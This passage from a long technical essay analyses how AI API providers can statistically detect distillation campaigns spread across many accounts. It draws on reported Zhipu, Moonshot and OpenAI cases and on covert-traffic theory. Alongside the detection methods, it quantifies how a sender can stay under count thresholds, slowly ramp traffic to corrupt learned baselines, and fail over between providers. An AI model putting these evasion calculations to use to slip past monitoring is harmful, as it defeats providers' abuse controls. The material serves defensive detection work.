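The same report describes a campaign with fewer accounts and many more requests from each. Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, allegedly rotated through 273 accounts. Over ten days in June, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in which Zhipu had Claude clean up captured reasoning for training. If all of them went through the 273 accounts, each account sent an average of about 2,800, or 282 a day, about fifty times the Moonshot figure. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days. If the same accounts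 sent all of those, the average was about 1,100 a day. Zhipu does not appear to have replied in public.

Moonshot's earlier campaign was also more concentrated. Anthropic's February figures for it were more than 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts, or at least 3,400 per account (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*).

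### An ordinary rate and no change point

If a provider has a million honest accounts that each send an average of 5 requests a day, a test on daily counts needs an average run length of a million days per account to limit false alarms to one a day across all accounts. This corresponds to a threshold of 13.8 nats.

A Zhipu account at 282 requests a day would pass that threshold within its first hour or two, though some honest customers with new coding agents would also be flagged. A Moonshot account at 5.6 requests a day adds only about 0.03 nats of evidence a day, so it would take more than a year to reach the threshold. It would send about 56 requests in ten days, and about one honest account in five sends at least that many by chance.

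Even this slow gain depends on the assumed baseline. If honest accounts average 5.6 requests a day instead of 5, the relay's accounts gain nothing. The provider can't use an account's own past as the baseline if the account was opened for the relay, because an account that collects answers from its first hour has no change point.

Examining the content of requests may not help much either. Khilar calls relays the hard case for detectors that do this, because the requests come from real users and may have the same distribution as everyone else's.

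According to CNN Chile, Anthropic says that proxy networks control hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts. If the relay spread its 30,000 requests a day over 200,000 accounts, each account would send about one request a week.

### Combining the accounts' scores

A provider can combine weak evidence from many accounts in several ways, and the best choice depends on how many accounts take part.

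The simplest rule runs a CUSUM on every account and raises an alarm when the largest CUSUM reaches a threshold. Because the rule uses only the largest, a thousand accounts that are each halfway to the threshold have no more effect than one.

In 2010 the statistician Yajun Mei proposed adding the CUSUMs of all the accounts and comparing the sum with a threshold. The method doesn't require the accounts to change at the same time, so it suits a proxy network that opens them over several weeks. Its drawback is that honest accounts' CUSUMs are often slightly above zero, and across many accounts these small amounts add noise to the sum.

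Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, developed a compromise called the mixture test. The provider guesses the fraction of accounts that take part, p₀. For each possible starting day, it computes the score ℓ of each account since that day and adds up

ln(1 − p₀ + p₀·e^ℓ)

over all accounts. The alarm goes off when the largest of these sums, over all starting days, reaches the threshold.

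With p₀ = 0.01, an account with a score of 0.3 nats adds only 0.003 to the sum. An account with 10 nats adds 5.4, which is roughly its score minus ln(1/p₀) ≈ 4.6. The formula therefore reduces weak scores to almost nothing and subtracts about 4.6 from strong ones, which keeps most of the noise from honest accounts out of the sum.

Xie and Siegmund compared the three rules in simulations with 100 streams of normally distributed data. They set the thresholds so that each rule had an average run length of about 5,000 periods. The table shows the average delay in periods after the mean of some streams rose by one standard deviation. The column for the largest score uses a version of the rule that doesn't require knowing the size of the rise in advance.

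| Streams that changed, out of 100 | Largest score | Sum of CUSUMs | Mixture test, p₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 23.0 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The largest score is the fastest test only when a single stream changes, and the mixture test is the fastest in every other row. The sum of CUSUMs becomes faster than the largest score somewhere between 3 and 10 affected streams. The mixture test's lead over the sum is partly because all the affected streams in the simulation changed at the same moment.

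The guess p₀ need not be exact. Xie and Siegmund found that guessing too high delays detection less than guessing too low, and that running two mixture tests side by side, one with a low p₀ and one with a high p₀, usually shortens the delay. When one stream in 400 changed, the pair took 17.8 periods to detect it, compared with 23.3 for a single test with p₀ = 0.1. They worked with normal data but say that the method extends to a wider family of distributions that includes the Poisson. *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014) later proved a strong optimality property for several CUSUM-based rules when an unknown subset of streams changes. The proof allows the streams to be correlated, as accounts on one platform usually are.

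None of these rules makes the test work on Moonshot's accounts. A CUSUM designed to detect a doubling from 5 requests a day has a reference value of 7.2, so an account averaging 5.6 adds hardly more to the sum than an honest one.

### Higher criticism and the detection boundary

Another way to combine accounts is to count how many of them look slightly unusual. David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed a test of this kind in 2004 from an idea of the statistician John Tukey, who called it higher criticism. Each account gets a p-value, the probability that an honest account sends at least as many requests. At any level t, about n·t of n honest accounts have a p-value below t. Higher criticism measures the surplus in standard deviations,

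(number of accounts with p ≤ t − n·t) / √(n·t·(1 − t)),

and takes the largest value over a range of levels.

Suppose that a thousand of the million accounts send an average of 65 requests in ten days instead of 50. Counting the accounts that reach 75 requests can detect them. About 580 honest accounts reach 75 by chance, with a standard deviation of 24, and the thousand add about 120 more, a surplus of five standard deviations. The total number of requests rises by 15,000, or 2.1 standard deviations, which is too little for an alarm. The largest count from any one account doesn't help much either, because keeping the chance of a false alarm at 1% across a million accounts requires a limit of about 95 requests, and there is only about a 25% chance that any of the thousand reaches it.

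Arias-Castro and Wang (2015), in *The Sparse Poisson Means Model*, studied how small an excess any test could find among n Poisson counts with known baselines, when a small fraction n^(−β) of the counts are raised. They proved that there is a detection boundary below which every test does no better than guessing as n grows.

When more than about √n accounts take part (β below 1/2), the excess per account must exceed n^(β − 1/2) standard deviations. The sum of all the normalised counts reaches this boundary, so a plain total is as good as anything cleverer. When fewer take part, the excess must exceed √(2·r·ln n) standard deviations, where

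- r = β − 1/2 if β is between 1/2 and 3/4,
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))² if β is above 3/4.

Higher criticism reaches the boundary over this whole range, but the largest normalised count reaches it only above 3/4. The table applies the formulas to a million accounts, assuming a baseline of 50 requests per account in ten days.

| Accounts taking part | β | Excess per account at the boundary | Tests that reach it |
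|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 22 requests | largest count, higher criticism |
| 100 | 0.67 | 15 | higher criticism |
| 5,380 | 0.38 | 1.3 | sum |
| 50,000 | 0.22 | 0.14 | sum |

The theory describes the limit as n grows, so real tests need larger excesses than these. In the last two rows, the boundary is only one standard deviation of the total, which is too small for any provider to raise an alarm. In Arias-Castro and Wang's simulations with a million counts, the largest count was clearly the best test above β = 3/4, although higher criticism reaches the same boundary in theory. The largest count was nearly useless as a test when many counts had changed.

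The formulas also assume baselines well above ln n, which is 13.8 for a million accounts. For much smaller baselines, Arias-Castro and Wang found a different detection boundary. If few accounts take part, testing each one separately, with a threshold corrected for the number of accounts, is then enough. A baseline of 5 requests in a single day is roughly such a case. By their formula, a hundred accounts would each have to reach about 10 requests that day to be detectable.

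With 5,380 accounts, Moonshot's relay falls in the range where simply summing requests across all accounts is the best test. If honest accounts average exactly 5 requests a day, the relay's accounts sent about 31,000 more than the same number of honest accounts would have, which is 4.4 standard deviations of the ten-day total. Detecting that excess depends on knowing the baseline almost exactly. If honest accounts average 5.1, the expected total is a million requests too low, an error more than thirty times the relay's excess.

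### The relay as extra traffic

If the provider treats the relay's accounts as additional customers, all 300,000 requests are extra, not just the 31,000 above what the same number of average customers would send. The accounts would have sent nothing if nobody had opened them.

The million honest accounts send 50 million requests in ten days, with a standard deviation of 7,071 under the Poisson model. The relay's 300,000 requests add 42 standard deviations to that total. But real totals are overdispersed. If the total varies by 2% for reasons the provider can't predict, the standard deviation is a million requests, and the relay adds only 0.3 standard deviations.

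The relay's requests are a large share of the traffic in a small group of accounts. Suppose the newly opened accounts in one region normally send 200,000 requests in ten days, as 4,000 accounts would at 5 a day. If all of the relay's accounts are new and in this region, the count rises to 500,000. Even if the group's total has a standard deviation of 20%, or 40,000 requests, the excess is 7.5 standard deviations. The group's count has a change point on the day the relay starts, although no single relay account has one.

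A normal curve understates the chance of such a count in honest traffic, because counts that vary this much have a long right tail. Under a negative binomial model with the same 20% variation (r = 25), the score is 14.6 nats, so that chance is at most one in 2.2 million. If a single day's total also varies by 20%, the provider could raise the alarm after one day, when the group had sent 50,000 requests instead of the expected 20,000.

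New accounts behave erratically, though, so 20% may be too low. At 50% the relay stands out by only three standard deviations, and at 100% by 1.5. A provider could also count sign-ups. The 5,380 accounts would more than double the usual 4,000, so the provider might notice them before they sent any requests. This works only if the network opened them within a short time, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it did.

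### Searching through groups

The provider doesn't know in advance which attribute the relay's accounts share, so it has to scan many groups. It can group accounts by region, sign-up week and payment type, and by every combination of the three. With 50 regions, 52 weeks and ten payment types, there are 26,000 combinations.

As with time windows, each extra group is another chance of a false alarm. If the provider allows a 1% chance of a false alarm per ten-day period, the threshold is ln(50/0.01) = 8.5 nats for a scan of the 50 regions alone and 14.8 nats for a scan of all 26,000 combinations. The relay's 14.6 nats would exceed the first threshold and fall just short of the second.

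Testing a narrower group raises the threshold, but it can raise the score by more if all the relay's accounts fall inside the group. If those accounts also shared a payment type that only a tenth of honest newcomers use, the provider would expect 20,000 requests from the group and count 320,000, giving a score of about 300 nats at the same 20% variation.

Spreading the accounts across regions makes the relay harder to detect. If half its accounts were in Singapore and half in Japan, and each region's new accounts normally sent 200,000 requests, each region would score only 4.8 nats. Together they would score 9.5, assuming they vary independently, but a scan of all 1,225 pairs of regions needs a threshold of 11.7, so the pair would fall short.

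Testing every set of regions is harder still, because 50 regions have 2^50 subsets, or about a quadrillion. *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection* (Daniel Neill, 2012) shows how to find the highest-scoring subset without trying them all. As in the scan over time windows, a region with C requests and a baseline of B adds C·ln(μ) − B·(μ − 1) to the subset's score if the true rate is μ times the baseline. This is positive exactly when C/B is greater than (μ − 1)/ln(μ), so the best subset for any μ consists of all the regions whose ratio C/B is above some cutoff. The provider only has to sort the regions by this ratio and score the top one, the top two, and so on.

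The following table does this for five regions with invented counts.

| Regions, sorted by ratio | Requests | Expected | Ratio | Score of this region and those above it, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 19 | 10 | 1.90 | 3.2 |
| B | 34 | 20 | 1.70 | 7.2 |
| C | 66 | 50 | 1.32 | 8.3 |
| E | 84 | 80 | 1.05 | 5.3 |
| A | 38 | 40 | 0.95 | 3.9 |

The best subset is D, B and C, which scores 8.3 nats, while no single region scores more than about 4. The provider had to score only five of the 31 possible subsets to find it, and with 50 regions it would have to score only 50. With several attributes, the provider can find the best regions for a given set of sign-up weeks, then the best weeks for those regions, and repeat until the score stops rising. This is fast but may miss the best combination.

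The shortcut saves computing time but doesn't reduce the number of chances for a false alarm. With 50 regions of legitimate Poisson traffic, the best subset scores about 10 nats on average, because the search picks out every region that happens to be busy. Adding up the false-alarm probabilities of all the subsets gives a threshold of 39 nats, though simulation gives a lower one, as it does for overlapping time windows.

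The search would be nearly useless for finding the relay if applied to individual accounts. With a million accounts and ten-day counts, the best subset would be roughly the busiest quarter of all customers, and only about one in ninety of those accounts, some 3,000, would belong to the relay. The search needs groups that honest traffic is less likely to fill, and the best way to form them is by an attribute that the network can't easily vary.

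A provider can also start from accounts it already knows belong to a campaign. Khilar studied a case in which the provider had linked 30% of a campaign's accounts through metadata and then looked for others whose queries shifted in the same direction. The method recovered 96 to 100% of the campaign's accounts, but the thresholds were set in hindsight and the size of the campaign was known. These were not relay campaigns, whose queries would give the method less signal.

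### Honest customers in a flagged group

An alarm on a group does not identify which of its accounts are abusive. In the example, the region's new accounts consist of 5,380 from the relay and 4,000 honest ones. If the provider banned the whole group, 43% of the banned accounts would belong to honest users who happened to sign up recently in the same region.

The group may also consist entirely of honest users. A university course, a price cut or a popular new app could double the traffic from new accounts in Japan. Honest people often act together. Khilar mentions homework deadlines, when hundreds of students work on the same problems, and companies whose scripts send similar prompts from several accounts.

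Even identity checks cause some honest customers to lose their accounts, because Anthropic bans those who fail them. Assuming 2% of the 4,000 honest customers gave up or failed, the provider would wrongly lose 80 of them. A region with many proxy accounts also sets off the alarm repeatedly, so the same honest customers there have to prove who they are each time, while customers elsewhere never do.

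A group alarm is therefore more useful for choosing which accounts to investigate than for choosing which to ban. Within the flagged group, the provider can check for shared payment cards, reused internet addresses or sign-ups seconds apart. Checking 9,380 accounts takes much less work than checking a million, and a match is stronger evidence in a group whose request counts have already raised an alarm.

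## A sender who stays below the threshold: the theory of covert traffic

Moonshot's alleged relay sent so few queries through each account that a test on single accounts would have missed it. A sender who knows that the provider counts queries can deliberately stay below the threshold, so the provider needs to know how much such a sender can collect. Communications engineers have studied this question, first for radio messages whose existence the sender wants to hide, and later for extra traffic in computer networks.

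### Extra packets in a Poisson stream

In *Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2016), Jack sends Steve packets, the small units in which networks carry data, as a Poisson stream with rate λ over a time T. Alice may insert packets of her own, and Willie watches for this. Willie cannot read the packets or tell who sent them, but he knows λ and how, and at what rate, Alice would insert hers. For an AI model API, Jack's packets correspond to honest requests, Alice's to a collector's requests, and Willie to a provider that counts requests without reading them.

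Alice succeeds if Willie can do little better than guess. If he ignores the data and tosses a coin, his probability of a false alarm and his probability of missing her are each 0.5, so they sum to 1. Soltani and colleagues call Alice's traffic covert if this sum is at least 1 − ε even for Willie's best test, where ε is a small number.

"Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels" proves that Alice can insert on the order of √(λT) packets into a Poisson stream of rate λ over a time T and remain covert. If she inserts more than that order, Willie, who watches the stream, has a test that detects her with probability close to 1 once T is long enough.

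The proof uses the fact that the sum of two independent Poisson streams is also a Poisson stream. If Alice inserts packets at rate Δ, Willie sees a stream with rate λ + Δ instead of λ. Given the number of packets, the arrival times have the same distribution in both cases, so Willie's best test uses only the total count. The sum of his error probabilities is at least 1 − √(D/2), where D is the relative entropy between the two possible distributions of the total. D is at most Δ²T/(2λ). If Alice sets Δ to ε·√(2λ/T), the sum of his error probabilities stays above 1 − ε, and she inserts ε·√(2λT) packets on average.

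An account with the same assumed baseline of 20 queries an hour sends an average of 14,400 queries in 30 days, with a standard deviation of 120. Under the formula, a collector can add 17 queries over the month when ε = 0.1.

To show that Alice can't do much better, Soltani and colleagues have Willie raise the alarm if the total exceeds λT by more than √(λT/α), where α is the false-alarm probability he accepts. This rule works however Alice times her packets. For the account above and α = 1%, the margin is 1,200 queries. It is that wide because the proof uses an inequality that holds for any distribution. With the normal approximation, a margin of 280 is enough.

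The same paper finds that Alice can send far more information, in proportion to λT, by altering only the timing of Jack's packets. This doesn't help someone collecting model answers, because each answer requires a new request.

*Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to streams that are not Poisson. The gaps between packets can have any distribution, as long as they are independent and both sides know the distribution. Alice can then hide on the order of √N packets in a stream of N. API traffic does not meet the independence condition, because busy periods tend to follow busy periods.

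### The square-root law in queries

Most providers would accept a weaker standard than Willie's. They want few false alarms and need to catch a sender eventually. Suppose a sender adds d queries an hour to a baseline of λ. When d is small compared with λ, the relative entropy is approximately

I ≈ d²/(2λ)

Doubling the extra queries quadruples the evidence. Over n hours the evidence comes to n·d²/(2λ), and by Wald's theory a sequential test with false-alarm probability α needs about ln(1/α) nats on average. Setting the two equal and solving for the total number of extra queries, n·d, gives

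n·d ≈ √(2λn·ln(1/α))

This formula also gives the scan statistic's minimum detectable excess when the threshold is ln(1/α). Here it gives the number of extra queries a sender can hide. For λ = 20 queries per hour, 30 days and α = 1%, that is about 364 queries, or one every two hours. The sender gains little by spreading queries over a longer period. The limit is 66 extra queries for a single day and about 1,270 for a year, which is only about three and a half times the 30-day total for twelve times the wait.

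An excess of 364 queries is poorly hidden. It is three standard deviations of the monthly total, and a provider that checked the total once, at the end of the month, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would catch it about three times in four. The same check would miss an excess of 280 half the time. With the 17 queries allowed by Soltani and colleagues' standard, the provider could do little better than guess. The provider's exposure is therefore at most about 364 queries a month from a sender who accepts a real risk of losing the account.

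Khilar derives the same law for a monitor that examines topics instead of volume. If a share p of ordinary queries falls in the region a collector wants, then over n queries the collector can hide only about √(2p(1 − p)n·ln(1/α)) extra queries there. For a group of accounts that sent 1,640 queries a week, with a measured share of 1.48%, the limit was about 51 extra queries in twelve weeks, on top of the roughly 290 that ordinary use at that volume would include.

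### Twenty-four thousand accounts

Anthropic counted about 24,000 accounts in the three campaigns it described in February. If each had the assumed baseline and the provider judged each one alone, the accounts could hide 24,000 × 364, or 8.7 million, extra queries a month. If the provider added up the evidence from all the accounts, the limit would grow only with the square root of their number, to 364 × √24,000, or about 56,000 extra queries a month. That is a little over two per account.

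Pooling therefore cuts the hidden volume by a factor of 155 if the provider knows which 24,000 accounts to pool. If it has to pool all 100,000 customers, the limit on hidden volume is about 115,000.

These figures also depend on the ordinary traffic, as the next table shows. "Overdispersed" means a variance five times the mean, as in the earlier negative binomial example.

| Ordinary traffic and test | Hidden in 30 days, accounts judged alone | Hidden in 30 days, evidence pooled |
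|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 1% false alarms per test | 8.7 million | 56,000 |
| Poisson, 1% chance of any false alarm among 100,000 customers | 16 million | 56,000 |
| Overdispersed hourly counts, accounts independent | 20 million | 126,000 |
| Poisson, plus an unpredictable 1% swing shared by all accounts | 14 million | 10 million |

In the last row, pooling loses most of its benefit, because a fluctuation that all the accounts share, such as a holiday or a price change, doesn't average out.

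*Fundamental scaling laws of covert DDoS attacks* (Ramtin, Nain and colleagues, 2021) proved the corresponding law for many senders at one moment. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a target with traffic from many hijacked devices. In the paper's model, the attacker controls devices in n homes, and an internet provider receives a packet count from every home router each minute. The attacker chooses the fraction q of homes to use and the amount of traffic μ that each one adds.

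The attack is covert if the average extra traffic per home, q·μ, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the attack traffic doesn't vary too much. The total across all n homes then grows as √n. If q·μ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, a provider can detect the attack by averaging the counts once n is large enough. Up to a constant factor, an attacker with 10,000 homes can use about 100 of them at full strength, and one with a million can use about 1,000.

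Ramtin and colleagues modelled household traffic as a mixture of normal distributions rather than as Poisson counts, because the mixture fitted two months of records from more than 5,000 routers. The homes differed widely, with the five components averaging from about 8 to just over 1,000 packets a second. The square-root law requires the homes to vary independently and their variation to have a limit, both weaker conditions than Poisson counts.

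The researchers tested the theory by adding synthetic attack traffic, modelled on the Mirai botnet's code, to draws from the real records. They held the false-alarm rate at 1% and weakened the attack as the number of homes grew. The attack went from almost always detected to almost never detected near the predicted point, and the change became sharper with more homes. A detector given the attack's distribution showed this change with 1,000 homes when every home took part. With the same number of homes, a detector that used only the average count needed a stronger attack to show it.

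Most of these tests drew each home's count from a different moment, which removes any rise and fall that the homes share. A further test drew all the counts from a single minute, and the change again appeared at the predicted point. But comparing homes within one minute is easier than predicting next month's total, so we can learn little from this result about the shared rise and fall in the table.

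In *Are Covert DDoS Attacks Facing Multi-Feature Detectors Feasible?*, Ramtin, Towsley and colleagues proved that the square-root law also holds for detectors that use several traffic measurements at once, assuming the measurements follow a joint normal distribution. An API provider that counted tokens as well as requests would reduce how much traffic a sender could hide, but that amount would still grow with the square root of the number of accounts.

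### Cover traffic and a known baseline

The theory assumes that Alice hides her packets among Jack's. An account opened only to collect answers has no honest traffic to hide in, so all of its queries are extra and the 364-query allowance does not apply. Its operators could send filler requests, but they would have to pay for 14,400 of them a month to hide 364 useful ones, or about 40 for each useful request.

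Customers' requests can provide genuine cover traffic. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests to make patterns harder to find. A reseller or a relay like Moonshot's gets such requests at no cost because its own customers pay for them. It is unknown whether the network's mixed requests had anything like a steady Poisson rate.

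The provider's knowledge of the baseline matters just as much. Willie knows λ exactly, but a provider has to estimate it, and a new account has no earlier traffic to estimate it from. If the provider uses the previous month's traffic and the honest rate is stable, the error in the estimate doubles the variance, and the sender can hide about 515 queries instead of 364. But if the honest rate drifts by 2% for reasons the provider can't predict, the sender can hide 2% of the traffic indefinitely, so the hidden amount grows in proportion to time. That is about 290 queries a month and 3,500 a year, compared with 1,270 a year under the square-root law.

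In the theory, Alice also knows λ, and she must choose her rate to suit how long Willie watches. A sender outside the provider knows neither the window length nor the threshold, and so must either stay well below the limit or learn it by losing accounts.

### Queries collected before the alarm

Against a CUSUM designed for the sender's rate, the average delay is about ln(γ)/I, where γ is the average run length. Multiplying by the sender's d extra queries an hour, and using I ≈ d²/(2λ), gives the number of extra queries collected before the alarm:

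2λ·ln(γ)/d

A sender who halves the rate therefore collects twice as much per account but takes four times as long to do it. The table uses the exact relative entropy, an assumed baseline of 20 queries an hour, and the run length of 2.4 million hours used earlier. Each row assumes a CUSUM designed for the rise in that row.

| Extra queries per hour | Relative entropy, nats per hour | Average time to alarm | Extra queries collected |
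|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.16 | 7 hours | 68 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 25 hours | 127 |
| 2 | 0.097 | 6 days | 303 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 25 days | 597 |
| 0.5 | 0.0062 | 99 days | 1,185 |

These first-order estimates set the threshold with Lorden's conservative bound, so they overstate the detection delay when the sender adds only a few queries an hour. With an exact threshold, one extra query an hour would trigger the alarm after about 17 days and 400 extra queries.

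The design assumption matters more. A CUSUM designed for 30 queries an hour has a blind band that includes 21, so it would raise no useful alarm. A CUSUM designed for 21 has a reference value of 20.5, and if the honest rate were 20.5 instead of 20, the running sum would no longer fall back between busy spells. This second design therefore requires the provider to know the customer's normal rate to well within 2.5%, which it seldom does.

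A collector in a hurry is limited by the number of accounts it has. If the provider bans each account when it triggers an alarm, collecting a million answers takes about 14,700 accounts at ten extra queries an hour per account, or 1,700 at one an hour. The slower collection takes 25 days, which may be too long for a company trying to copy a model before its next release.

In the extreme case, a sender slows down as the provider's test becomes stricter. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies an adversary who brings the raised rate closer to the normal rate as γ grows. The adversary aims for a detection delay of the same order as the time to a false alarm, which would make the test useless. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) analyses the same strategy against a CUSUM that updates continuously.

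By the standard formulas for the continuous CUSUM, this point is at about 1/γ nats of evidence an hour. The average time to a true alarm is then about half the average time to a false one. With γ = 2.4 million hours and a baseline of 20 queries an hour, the sender could add only one query every ten days, or 36 a year, per account. Across 24,000 accounts, that would still be 860,000 queries a year. A pooled test with a threshold of 14.7 nats would detect this traffic in about two months, but only if the baseline were accurate to 0.02%.

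### A baseline that keeps learning

A baseline that follows recent counts, as in Lambert and Liu's method, also rises when traffic grows slowly, so a patient sender can raise the count that the detector treats as normal.

Suppose the detector's baseline moves 5% of the way towards the newest daily count each day. When an account grows steadily, its baseline lags by about twenty days' growth. An account that grows by 10% a month therefore stays about 6% above its baseline, even after a year, when it sends three times as many queries as it did at the start.

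A sensitive test could detect a lasting gap of 6%, but an honest customer whose business grows by 10% a month produces the same gap. A provider that doesn't want to flag its successful customers therefore has to ignore gaps of this size, including those produced by a slow sender.

In 2009, Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues studied how a sender can mislead detectors that monitor traffic on large networks and retrain regularly. A sender who adds a little more traffic in each training period shifts the detector's model of normal traffic until it misses an attack it would have caught at first. The researchers called this a "boiling frog" attack. Their detector learned the variation of the traffic as well as its level, so extra variation in the training data also harmed detection.

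To fix this, they replaced averages and variances with robust statistics, such as medians, which a few unusual values can't move far. This works well when only some of the training data are bad, but a ramp that is present on every recent day moves the median too.

A campaign can corrupt the threshold in the same way. If the provider sets its threshold from the highest scores of past weeks, a campaign already running in those weeks raises the threshold and becomes harder to detect. Khilar measured this effect in detectors that examine the content of chat logs.

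### How a provider can respond

The direct way to counter a slow ramp is to freeze the reference: the provider compares each account with a fixed early period and moves the reference only after checking the account. The account that grows by 10% a month from 20 queries an hour would pass 24.7, the reference value of the CUSUM designed for 30, a little over two months after the freeze. Every honest customer that grew as fast would also pass it, and the provider would have to check each one.

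Using baselines over several time scales reduces this problem. The account that is 6% above its baseline from recent weeks is 77% above its level of six months ago. Fast baselines catch jumps and slow ones catch gradual increases, and the provider can set a high limit for the slow ones so that ordinary growth doesn't trigger an alarm. A sender would have to stay below every limit, so in the long run its traffic could grow no faster than the provider lets customers' traffic grow without a check.

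Pooling helps if the accounts in a campaign grow together, because the group's growth can be unusual even when no single account's is. Anthropic's February report gives some reason to expect this. It describes synchronised traffic from DeepSeek's accounts, with identical patterns and coordinated timing, which Anthropic interpreted as load balancing, partly to avoid detection. Spreading the load evenly makes each account look ordinary but also makes the accounts resemble one another.

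An absolute quota has no baseline for a sender to corrupt. It limits a campaign to the number of accounts multiplied by the quota, regardless of when the sender makes the queries. Its weakness is that honest customers send different numbers of queries. A quota of 15,000 a month would leave room for only 600 abusive queries in an account that normally sends 14,400, but 14,900 in one that normally sends 100. The quota therefore has to depend on the type of account, with a low limit for new and unverified ones.

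Each of these limits is more effective when accounts cost more. Suppose a working account costs an operator 20 dollars. If the provider judges each account separately and each can hide 364 queries a month, the accounts add about 5 cents to the price of each answer in the first month. If the provider could pool the evidence from all 24,000 accounts, each could hide only about 2.4 queries, and the accounts would add over 8 dollars to the price of each answer. Under pooling, the operator would also need four times as many accounts to double the hidden volume. Identity and payment checks raise the cost of an account.

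### Several providers and automatic failover

The September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and deliberately spread their operations over providers, platforms and pathways "to avoid single-point detection". The advisory gives no query counts per account, so we cannot tell from it how close any campaign came to the limits above.

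Besides cloud companies and aggregators, its list of pathways includes the providers' own APIs and "transfer stations", a grey market of proxy services. It also mentions premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared by teams of developers. For a test on counts, each pathway is a separate stream with its own noise. If a campaign divides itself equally among four providers with similar traffic, and each provider judges only its own counts, the campaign can hide four times as much traffic as it could at one provider. If the four pooled their counts, it could hide only twice as much as at one.

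Sharing counts would therefore halve the hidden volume, which is a modest gain compared with the factor of 155 from pooling accounts. Sharing what the advisory calls intelligence, such as the networks behind the accounts, would probably help more, because each provider would then know which accounts to pool.

Another reported tactic is automated failover, in which traffic moves to a new pathway without human intervention when a provider blocks the old one. This keeps the collection going, but it should also cause a sudden rise in the new pathway soon after the ban. A provider that watches its other streams in the hours after a ban doesn't have to search all possible starting times, so it can use a lower threshold. If the traffic moves to another company, only that company sees the rise, and it needs to hear about the ban to interpret it.

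The advisory recommends that providers monitor the ratio of usage to subscription, new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and throughput on the scale of a large business. A provider can judge all three against fixed standards rather than the account's history, so a slow ramp can't distort them, but a sender who stays small would pass all three.

The agencies also suggest subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. They report in the same document that the companies use quality evaluation to detect such countermeasures. Altering responses is a poor way to act on a doubtful alarm from a count test, because an honest customer flagged by mistake would receive worse answers without knowing it.

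### From first activity to disruption at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI reported a campaign against its models in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It first observed activity in the first week of July and says the operators sought protected reasoning, the model's internal record of its work. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that activity began at low volume on 1 July and spiked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern. OpenAI had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that the investigation found related prompts across more than 15,000 users.

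OpenAI attributes a core cluster of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but says it is unclear whether all the operators belonged to a single actor. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

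The campaign was disrupted 27 days after the first observed activity and four days after the spike began. Neither interval is a detection delay in the sense used here. Companies often find the earliest activity by looking back after an alarm, and the press accounts don't give the date on which OpenAI first noticed the campaign. The four days also include any time OpenAI took to investigate, ban accounts and coordinate with the outside providers that some of the activity passed through.

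The volumes do show which counts could have revealed the spike. It averaged four requests per user over two days. If we assume a baseline of 20 requests an hour per user, the square-root law would allow about 94 extra requests per account in that time, so a test on single accounts could not have detected the spike. For 4,000 known accounts pooled, the limit is about 6,000 extra requests, well below the 16,000 observed. But those 16,000 would have been only 0.4% of the accounts' combined traffic, so a baseline error larger than 0.4% would have hidden them.

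A count of only the requests that fit the pattern would have been far more sensitive, as with the repeated instruction in the Gemini campaign. If honest users sent 100 such requests in two days (also assumed), a count of 200 would score 39 nats, and the campaign sent 16,000. The three quiet weeks in July may reflect the time it took to recognise the pattern, or a volume too small to attract attention. OpenAI's dates fit either explanation.

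The operators raised their volume on 24 July, giving up whatever cover the low volume had provided. A sender following the theory would have kept to the slow rate and accepted a long wait. The quiet weeks may have been a trial, with the spike marking the start of the real collection, or the operators may have expected OpenAI to close the route soon and taken what they could.

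## Forty-one weeks of chat logs: a count scan tested beside content detectors

The calculations for the 2026 campaigns use assumed baselines because providers keep their logs private. Khilar tested detectors on real chat traffic in the October 2026 preprint that also gave the square-root law for topics. Khilar is the preprint's only author, and its code is public.

### Simulated campaigns in a real log

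The traffic comes from WildChat, a public log of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar designed and tuned the detectors on the last 24 weeks of a 56-week log ending in April 2024, then froze the code and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from 6 May to 1 September 2024.

The study treats each hashed IP address, a scrambled version of the sender's internet address, as one account. This merges people who share an address and splits a person who uses several. WildChat records consumer chat, which may differ from API traffic. The study also leaves out the least active accounts, so it would miss someone who sends few messages to avoid detection.

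Khilar replaced 50 ordinary accounts in each test week with 50 colluding ones. Each colluder sent about 33 queries a week, as many as a typical user, and together they sent about 1,640. A single account's query count therefore can't reveal that it is colluding, and only the subjects of its queries can. The colluders made up 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts, a far larger share than any provider would face.

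Three kinds of campaign matter most here:

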